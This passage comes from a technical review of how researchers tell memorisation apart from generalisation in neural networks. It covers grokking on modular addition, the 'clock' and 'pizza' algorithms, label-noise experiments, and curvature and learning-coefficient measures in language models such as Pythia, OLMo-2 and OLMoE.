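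Changes during training also cast doubt on this way of measuring size. In the networks that grokked, compressibility peaked just after the plateau, at 67% above its final level, then fell as the weights became more wave-like. This is probably because deleting individual weights works well for a matrix with many near-zero entries, whereas a wave has sizeable entries almost everywhere. A count of Fourier components would probably have shown the opposite trend.

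### Simple procedures that are wrong

Even a perfect measure of storage would show only that a network has learned something simple. For example, suppose we train a network on addition modulo 113, using only the 6,441 pairs for which $a+b$ is less than 113. Ordinary addition, without the wrap-around, gets all of these pairs right and the other 6,328 wrong. It can also have a lower dimension than the correct rule, because it only needs to place the numbers on a line, which has one dimension, whereas the correct rule needs a circle, which takes two.

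Most grokking experiments avoid this by choosing training pairs at random, so many of them wrap around. Other tasks have shortcuts that fail only rarely. In the grid task, adding up the cells is usually enough to recognise an ordered grid, because most of its cells have the same sign. The sum is a single direction in the input, while the energy depends on 512 pairs of neighbours. But the sum fails on ordered grids in which the two signs balance.

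*Grokking vs. Learning* included such grids in the training data so that its networks would learn the energy. Networks in earlier studies had learned a mixture of the two quantities. Low training loss therefore rules out a shortcut only if the training data contain enough cases where the shortcut fails. Elliott and colleagues' corner-seeking policy was also a shortcut, and it had a much lower LLC than the cheese-finding policy.

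### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks can also learn different correct procedures for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles but used the circles differently.

The transformer with ordinary attention used the circular rule described by Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It multiplies the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ to add their angles. In the other transformer, attention gave every position the same weight, so it could only average the two vectors at that stage. The average lies at the midpoint between them,

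$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

For a fixed sum, all midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if locating a topping on a sliced pizza. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLUs. The scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

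$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza method weak when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The paper's pizza network relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factors are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the frequency-17 circle gives almost no information and the answer has to come from the other two. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the six strongest directions of the embedding, which contain three circles, the pizza network was 91.4% accurate and the clock network was 100% accurate.

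"The Clock and the Pizza" didn't measure effective dimension, but counting directions would probably not separate the clock and pizza methods, since both use two directions per circle. A difference in the counts could also be misleading. The pizza network's embedding contained three further circles, which would raise a count based on the embedding alone even though they had little effect on the network's answers.

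Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart with two measures designed for the purpose. The first compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The similarity between these responses was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network. The second, which they consider more decisive, measures how little the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

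The distinction between the clock and pizza methods matters for predicting where a network is least reliable, and for explaining a change in dimension late in training, which could be a switch between two correct methods. It doesn't matter for telling whether a network has memorised its data. There are also more than two methods. Zhong and colleagues found some networks that didn't use circles at all, and the small network in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* produced periodic scores without placing its inputs on a clean circle.

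### A rule and a lookup table in the same network

A network can have both a rule and a lookup table, not just one or the other as the argument assumes. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) showed this in *To grok or not to grok* by replacing some training labels with random ones. A network can fit the random labels only by memorising them, while the remaining labels still follow the rule.

Their main network had 500 hidden units and trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the labels corrupted. Without regularisation, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the test data and the training data, including the corrupted labels. Its hidden units formed two groups, one with high Fourier participation ratios and one with low ratios. Deleting units from the low end made the network stop reproducing the corrupted labels but left test accuracy high. When the deletions started from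 the high end instead, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the corrupted labels.

The units are less clearly divided in other networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks on half of the table modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels wrong. With 80% wrong, the unmodified networks did poorly on test pairs, but keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights made test accuracy almost perfect. The discarded components mostly retained the memorised labels. Selecting whole units helped much less, so the rule and the lookup table must have shared many units.

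In this case, a single number for the whole network would barely show whether it had learned the rule. Storing all 6,384 training labels at 6.82 bits each takes about 43,500 bits. A network that uses a 5,000-bit rule must also store which labels are wrong and what those labels are, which takes another 39,400 bits. Its total of 44,400 bits is slightly higher than the total for pure memorisation.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a network has learned and how well it performs. Its networks had learned the phases of the waves in the circular rule but were only 0.40% accurate because of label noise. Idealised networks built from the same phases were 95.8% accurate. Such reconstructions use the researchers' knowledge of the rule as well as the trained weights, and Liu and Lu acknowledge that their filter depends on knowing the task's structure.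 So these results don't provide a general way to find a hidden rule.

The premise that the network fits its training data can also fail when some labels are corrupted. When Doshi and colleagues used strong weight decay, the network learned the rule and gave the correct answers even for the pairs with corrupted labels. Test accuracy was 100%, but training accuracy was only about 65%. Comparing only networks with low training loss would exclude this network and keep the one that had also memorised the errors.

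The outcome can depend on small changes in weight decay. With 10% of the labels corrupted, Wang and colleagues found that a network without weight decay memorised everything and failed on the test data. With weight decay of 0.0001 it learned both the rule and the corrupted labels, at 0.0005 it kept only the rule, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Very strong weight decay can also destroy a rule the network has already learned. In one of Doshi and colleagues' runs, the weights kept shrinking towards zero after the network had generalised, and accuracy on both training and test data fell to chance.

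The regularisation method affects which measures can detect the change. Weight decay and dropout turned most of the memorising units into wave-like ones. Batch normalisation left the memorising units in place but reduced their influence on the output. A count of directions in the first layer's weights would therefore still include those units' directions, even if the network no longer used what they had stored.

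### What to combine with a low value

A low value alone can support the claim that a network stores less than a lookup table of its training data would require. This claim needs an estimate of the value a lookup table would have in the same architecture. One can get this estimate as Varma and colleagues did, by training several networks on random labels and measuring each at a similar training loss. For modular addition, the random labels should be the same for $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$, since a lookup table for the real task can also ignore the order. If a network scores well below all the random-label networks, it has probably used some regularity in its data, though that regularity may still be a shortcut.

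Testing the network on unseen examples shows whether the regularity extends to them, if they include cases where likely shortcuts fail. Effective dimension can add to what accuracy shows, because two networks trained on correct labels may both be perfect on training and test data while one still has much of its old lookup table. A higher effective dimension at the same training loss would be a reason to look for that table.

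Analysing the circuit is necessary to identify the procedure, and it also explains the value of the effective dimension. The output matrix in Nanda and colleagues' transformer has a rank of about 10, but one couldn't have inferred from this that the network was adding angles without also knowing its five frequencies.

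## Evidence from language models

In modular addition, researchers can train networks on random labels to see how the measures behave under pure memorisation, and can test a network on unseen pairs to see whether it has learned the rule. Neither comparison carries over cleanly to language models. Researchers have still measured the LLC, curvature and intrinsic dimension in language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but they have had to set new criteria for what counts as memorising.

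### Why the clean test disappears

A language model both memorises and generalises. It may reproduce a licence agreement word for word and then answer a new question. Many abilities fall between the two. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that Paris is the capital of France, a fact that a model has to store but can use in sentences that were not in its training data. A single effective dimension for the whole model mixes all these cases.

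The model also never reaches a point at which it has fitted its training data. Text is only partly predictable, so even a perfect model would have a training loss above zero. During pretraining, the main phase of training on a very large collection of text, most models see each passage only about once, so the loss on each new batch measures generalisation to text of the same kind.

Language models also have no single grokking onset. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model learned common word sequences thousands of steps before it could learn from context. A negative control would be a model of the same size trained on random text, and training it would take about as much compute as training the original. Only one of the four tests, the requirement to use training data alone, is still easy to meet.

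### Compressibility and the LLC in Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimated LLC against a practical measure of complexity, which is how coarsely one can round a model's weights before its loss rises too much. They used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000.

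The rounding, called quantisation, uses a limit $m$ and an even number $n_q$. Weights beyond $\pm m$ become $\pm m$, and every weight moves to the nearest multiple of

$$\Delta=\frac{m}{n_q/2-1}.$$

With $m=0.7$ and $n_q=16$, the spacing is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 1.1 becomes 0.7. Each weight then takes $\log_2 16=4$ bits. Urdshals and colleagues chose the $m$ that gave the lowest loss after rounding. They then found the critical $n_q$, the smallest value at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5. A rise of 0.5 increases the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 65%. A model with a higher critical $n_q$ is harder to compress.

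Over a large range of checkpoints, the critical $n_q$ rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate $\hat\lambda$, and a straight line explained at least 98% of the variance for each model. Other tolerances gave similar curves. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities mostly rise during training. A plot of the critical $n_q$ against the training step looks much the same, so the close fit is weak evidence of a relationship specific to the LLC.

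The theory behind the comparison is also loose at this tolerance. Rounding is safe if a grid cell of width $h$ around the trained weights fits inside the low-loss region. Comparing only the volumes, with $d$ weights and multiplicity 1, gives $h^d\leq\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, or

$$\text{bits per weight}\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

By this formula, the number of bits, $\log_2 n_q$, rather than $n_q$ itself, should grow linearly with the LLC, although the difference may be hard to see over a narrow range. The factor $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is 1 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and $\lambda$ can't exceed $d/2$, so the formula allows at most half a bit per weight. But the coarsest grid the rounding rule permits has $n_q=4$, which takes two bits. The constants the formula omits must therefore matter more than the LLC.

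A simpler explanation is that both numbers follow the total curvature, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, rounding to spacing $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/24$, so a larger trace requires a finer grid. The sampler used $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$, which puts its curvature threshold at $\gamma/(n\beta)=10$. For directions with curvature well below 10, $\hat\lambda$ is approximately the trace divided by 20. If most directions are that flat, the agreement shows that the sampler responds to the loss landscape, but not that it measures the exponent in the volume law. The quadratic approximation may fail when the loss rises by 0.5, so testing this explanation would require computing the trace at the same checkpoints.

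The relation is weaker for other kinds of compression:

- Factorisation keeps only the strongest singular directions of selected weight matrices. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, but in the largest model the curve flattened late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight also did more damage at a higher LLC. Noise of the same size on every weight showed no simple relation, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
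- Pruning removed randomly chosen attention heads and then retrained the model for 1,000 steps. The results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.
- Without the search for the best $m$, the linear fits for quantisation became worse.

The absolute values of the estimates are clearly wrong. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues call them unrealistic. Better estimates would take a lot of compute, since one estimate for the largest model took 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end AI processor, with chains of only 100 steps.

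In the larger Pythia models, $\hat\lambda$ rose smoothly with training, whereas it falls when a small network groks. The rise could come from memorised text, new abilities or both, and a single estimate for the whole model can't distinguish these. Urdshals and colleagues note that much of a model's capacity goes to memorisation that particular abilities may not need.

### The LLC of single attention heads

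Comparing parts of one model avoids some of these problems. Attention heads in the same layer have the same number of weights and have trained on the same text for the same length of time, so none of these can explain a difference in their LLCs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using the two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages.

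To get the LLC of one head, one holds all the other weights at their trained values. Let $V_{\text{head}}(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's own weights that change the loss by less than $t$. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{head}}=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V_{\text{head}}(t/2)}{V_{\text{head}}(t)}.$$

This is the number of extra bits needed to specify the head each time one halves the tolerated change in loss. One can also restrict the data by computing the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. The sampler then changes only the head's weights and draws its batches from that text.

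Wang and colleagues sorted the attention heads by what they do. Some attend to the previous or current token, and induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing one mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. A clustering algorithm given only the heads' LLC curves over training recovered the same groups. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower LLC did jobs that a short algorithm can describe, such as induction or matching brackets.

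The experiment supports the idea that storing more raises the local learning coefficient (LLC), but memorising a multigram is different from memorising a training example. A common phrase also occurs in new text, so a head that stores it improves predictions there too. The experiment distinguishes heads that store large tables from heads that carry out short procedures within a model, and both kinds generalise.

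The data-restricted LLCs are more specific. On code, the induction heads in the second layer had much higher LLCs than the multigram heads, as expected, since code often repeats names and syntax. Two induction heads with almost the same LLC on ordinary text differed clearly on code. When Wang and colleagues removed the head with the higher LLC on code, the worst-affected predictions tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which is independent evidence that the difference was real.

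Wang and colleagues also measured LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. The LLC of the first-layer multigram heads on this text fell late in training. The researchers suspected that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting second-layer heads that handle harder patterns, such as nested brackets. When they blocked the first-layer heads' output to the bracket-matching head, the loss on nested brackets rose, starting at about the predicted point in training. So a head's LLC on one kind of text can fall because its function has changed, without the head replacing a lookup table with a rule.

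Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. The method would therefore be much less useful without checkpoints from earlier in training.

### Separating memorised content by curvature

Merullo and colleagues separate directions within the weight matrices instead of whole heads. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights stops the model from reciting it. Merullo and colleagues argue that, averaged over a large dataset, the loss is less curved along the directions used for memorisation than along those used by general mechanisms. Each memorised example depends on its own directions, which hardly matter for other text, whereas many examples share the directions of a general mechanism.

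Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10,000 examples has a private direction with curvature 100 on that example and 0 on all others. Each private direction then has an average curvature of 0.01 over the dataset, while a shared direction with curvature 1 on every example has an average of 1, a hundred times as much. A soft count with threshold 0.1 would give 0.91 for the shared direction and 0.09 for each private one. The model's total count would depend on how many private directions there are, and the total alone wouldn't show whether shared or private directions had produced it.

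Finding these directions requires an approximation, because the full Hessian of a model with billions of weights is far too large to compute. The method, known as K-FAC, works on one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text and record the vectors $a$ that enter $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output.
2. Average the products $aa^{\mathsf T}$ and $gg^{\mathsf T}$ to get two matrices, $A$ and $G$.
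3. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$. Each pair defines a direction $u_iv_j^{\mathsf T}$ in the space of $W$, and the product of the two eigenvalues approximates its curvature.
4. Write $W$ as a sum of these directions, keep the steepest ones until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

If $G$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and $A$ has 5 and 1, the four curvatures are 50, 10, 5 and 1. The steepest direction accounts for 76% of the total curvature, so keeping 60% of the total would delete the other three directions.

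Merullo and colleagues applied the method to the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model whose training text is public. At one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger on recited text than on ordinary text, while activations along the steepest tenth were 26% stronger on ordinary text. They then deleted the flattest directions in three later layers of that model, keeping 60% of the curvature.

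The table shows how often the models still recited a passage exactly. The unedited models could recite all the test passages. The models had to continue the training passages for 48 tokens and the historical quotations for 8.

| Model | Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7 billion | Delete flat directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
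| 7 billion | Delete weak singular directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7 billion | Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 1 billion | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1 billion | Delete flat directions | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1 billion | Delete weak singular directions | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | Trained mask | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

The trained mask is an existing method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. It worked well on passages similar to those examples but poorly on the quotations, which were not among them. The curvature method didn't train on memorised passages, but the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit. Curvature had only a small advantage over singular values in the larger model, where deleting weak singular directions suppressed recitation about equally well with slightly lower perplexity. In the smaller model,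 curvature did better on the quotations.

The edit also weakened other abilities that depend on the flat directions. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on questions that required stored facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined more than recall of common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed little.

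Arithmetic is the difficult case for using curvature to detect memorisation. The model may have memorised sums, or it may have a general procedure that it needs for only a small share of its training text. Such a procedure would also look flat when curvature is averaged over that text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions may contain precise and sophisticated structure. Flatness is therefore better evidence that the model rarely uses a direction than that the direction stores memorised examples.

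They also ran a cleaner test in which the memorised items are known, though it uses images. They trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters after giving 10% of its training images random labels. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had a general solution alongside the memorised labels, and removing the right parts exposed it, as in the networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on modular addition with partly corrupted labels.

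### The intrinsic dimension of memorised text

The text itself may also affect what a model memorises. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of 1,000 passages, each 150 tokens long, from the training data of the GPT-Neo models. Arnold ran each passage through BERT, an older language model, and applied the two-nearest-neighbour estimator to the resulting vectors. The estimated dimension was 2.08 for a paragraph from a website's privacy policy and 9.07 for a description of a lakeside town.

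Arnold then gave four models, with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, the beginning of each passage and checked whether they continued it word for word. The result depended on how often the passage occurred in the training data:

| Copies in the training data | Effect of a higher intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Less memorisation in all four models |
| 10 to 100 | Somewhat less in large models, slightly more in small ones |
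| 100 to 1,000 | Almost no effect |

Arnold suggests that small models can't compress complex passages, so they memorise the ones that are repeated often enough. Arnold plots the trends but gives no numerical effect size. The plots divide the passages into 25 bins by dimension. If the 1,000 passages were spread evenly over the three ranges of copies, each bin would hold about 13. A single passage would then change a bin's memorisation rate by 7.5 percentage points, so small trends could be noise.

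The counts include only exact copies. Privacy policies and similar standard texts exist in many slightly different versions, so the models may have been trained on the low-dimensional passages more often than the counts indicate. Arnold acknowledges that near-duplicates account for most memorised content in large collections of text.

This finding concerns the dimension of a passage as BERT represents it, whereas the earlier measures describe the network that does the memorising, so it does not contradict the expectation that memorising takes more dimensions than generalising. It is compatible with the idea that simple text takes less storage and is therefore easier to memorise. The finding can help predict which passages a model will recite, but it gives no information about whether the model has learned a general procedure.

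### Searching for grokking in pretraining

If grokking happens during pretraining, it probably happens at different times for different abilities. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of OLMoE has many subnetworks, or experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and studied mathematics, code, common-sense questions and organic chemistry, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test samples for each.

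They counted a training sample as memorised from the step when its loss fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions, after removing the 10% of questions most likely to have been in the training data. They grouped the training samples by when the model memorised them, and the questions by when its answers became reliably correct. They then matched groups of samples to groups of questions by how similar their text was.

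Li and colleagues show four matched pairs from mathematics. In all four, the training loss levelled off well before accuracy rose, and the delay was longer for groups memorised later. They call this local grokking. They found no global grokking, in which most of the data are memorised together and accuracy then rises on most questions at once.

The word "memorised" is misleading here. In one set of robustness checks, the loss threshold ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, far too low to recite a passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can even count as memorised before the model has trained on it. The threshold therefore marks when the model's predictions stopped improving.

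The sharp rise in accuracy is also partly a result of the grouping. If a group contains the questions that the model answers correctly from a certain step onwards, its accuracy has to jump at that step. The matching shows that the texts are similar, but not that learning the training samples led to the correct answers. The results establish that benchmark accuracy can improve after the loss on related text has levelled off, but they don't establish that the model replaced a lookup table with a rule.

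Li and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change by recording the sequence of experts that each sample used and counting the edits needed to turn one sample's sequence into another's. This edit distance rose early in training and fell after the loss on the samples had levelled off, so related samples increasingly shared the same experts. Across checkpoints, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for edit distance and between −0.07 and 0.79 for training loss.

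These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of a single run, and Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any quantity that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy. A general drift is less likely, though, because the edit distance between mathematics samples and code samples did not fall steadily. A low edit distance is ambiguous on its own, because the distance was also low near the start of training, when nearly all samples used the same experts.

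The link to effective dimension is theoretical. Li and colleagues build a matrix $K$ whose entries measure how similarly the model treats each pair of inputs, given the experts those inputs use. They define the effective dimension as $\mathrm{tr}\big(K(K+aI)^{-1}\big)$, which is the soft count applied to $K$ instead of the Hessian. For two inputs that the model treats as unrelated, $K$ could be the identity matrix, and with $a=1$ the count is 1. If the model treats them identically, every entry of $K$ is 1, its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the count is 0.67.

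They prove that a lower effective dimension tightens a bound on the error, but the proof assumes that the choice of experts is fixed and that the experts stay close to their initial weights, neither of which holds in pretraining. They measured the effective dimension only in a one-layer network with 16 experts, using 200 artificial samples, where it rose with the edit distance. Nobody has shown that the effective dimension falls in OLMoE.

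### From these models to current ones

The table lists the largest language model in each of these studies and what the researchers compared the measure with.

| Measure | Largest language model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model | 6.9 billion parameters | Tolerance of compression |
| LLC of single heads | About 3 million | Job of the head, memorised multigrams |
| Average curvature of weight directions | 7 billion | Recitation and benchmark accuracy |
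| Intrinsic dimension of the text | 6 billion | Recitation |
| Similarity of expert sequences | 7 billion | Benchmark accuracy |
| Effective dimension of the expert choices | None, only a toy network | Similarity of expert sequences |

Models in current use can be much larger than the ones in these studies. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the largest Pythia model in the compression study. Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish their sizes. The gap is largest for the LLCs of single heads, which come closest to separating stored patterns from procedures but were measured in a model about 200,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

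None of these measures is a validated detector of generalisation. The results for compression, intrinsic dimension and expert sequences are correlations. So are the results for the LLCs of single heads, though some experiments on individual heads support them. The curvature study goes beyond correlation by showing that deleting flat directions reduces recitation. But the deletion also damages arithmetic, so flatness doesn't identify memorised content reliably enough to work as a detector.

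A better test would use training text that a model can only memorise, just as classifiers can only memorise random labels. Privacy researchers already insert artificial sequences called canaries into training data to test whether models reproduce them. One could train several models of the same architecture with different numbers of random canaries and compare them at the same loss on ordinary text. A measure of how much a model stores should rise with the number of canaries it has memorised. To detect generalisation as well, the measure would have to predict which models do better on new tasks.
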